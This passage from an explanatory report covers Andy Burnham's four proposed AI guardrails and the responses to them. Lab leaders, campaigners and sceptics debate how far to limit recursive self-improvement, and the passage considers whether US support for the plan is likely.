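Burnham replied that he had spoken to leading figures at the labs, including Anthropic, and that some had told him "intervention is needed". Amodei has since gone further in public. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he published an essay listing five things AI legislation should include, and The Straits Times has reported his plan for a "speed limit" on AI improving itself. None of Burnham's four guardrails would impose such a limit. Companies can have mixed motives for wanting rules, because a large lab can afford safety tests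 that might ruin a small competitor.

Burnham's central principle was not new, and campaigners had already asked for more than he offered. In September, several heads of state issued a joint statement called "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, responded that governments must press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately (*We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel, 2026). Burnham's plan is weak by that standard, because a company could meet all four guardrails and still automate its research as fast as it liked.

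Others doubt that the danger is real enough to plan around. Two weeks before the hearing, Salvaggio called recursive self-improvement speculative and linked it to the AI boom, noting that Anthropic was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company about to sell shares benefits when people believe its product will soon improve itself. But AISI, which has no shares to sell, reached a conclusion similar to Anthropic's, although it relied partly on the companies' figures.

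Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, was more doubtful about the timetable and suggested it "could shift dramatically", judging by Burnham's first four months in office. The delay to the National Cyber Action Plan gives some support to this.

Opposition parties and foreign governments said little about the guardrails in the first week's coverage. Helen Whately asked McFadden that afternoon about the DWP's risk rating. Burnham had made the plan harder for Conservatives to criticise by praising Rishi Sunak for founding AISI.

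Burnham said that conversations with other leaders had shaped his proposals, but Downing Street's announcement did not name any country that supported them. US support matters most, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there. Burnham told Byrne that "guardrails" was President Trump's word, perhaps hinting that Trump was the person he most needed to persuade.
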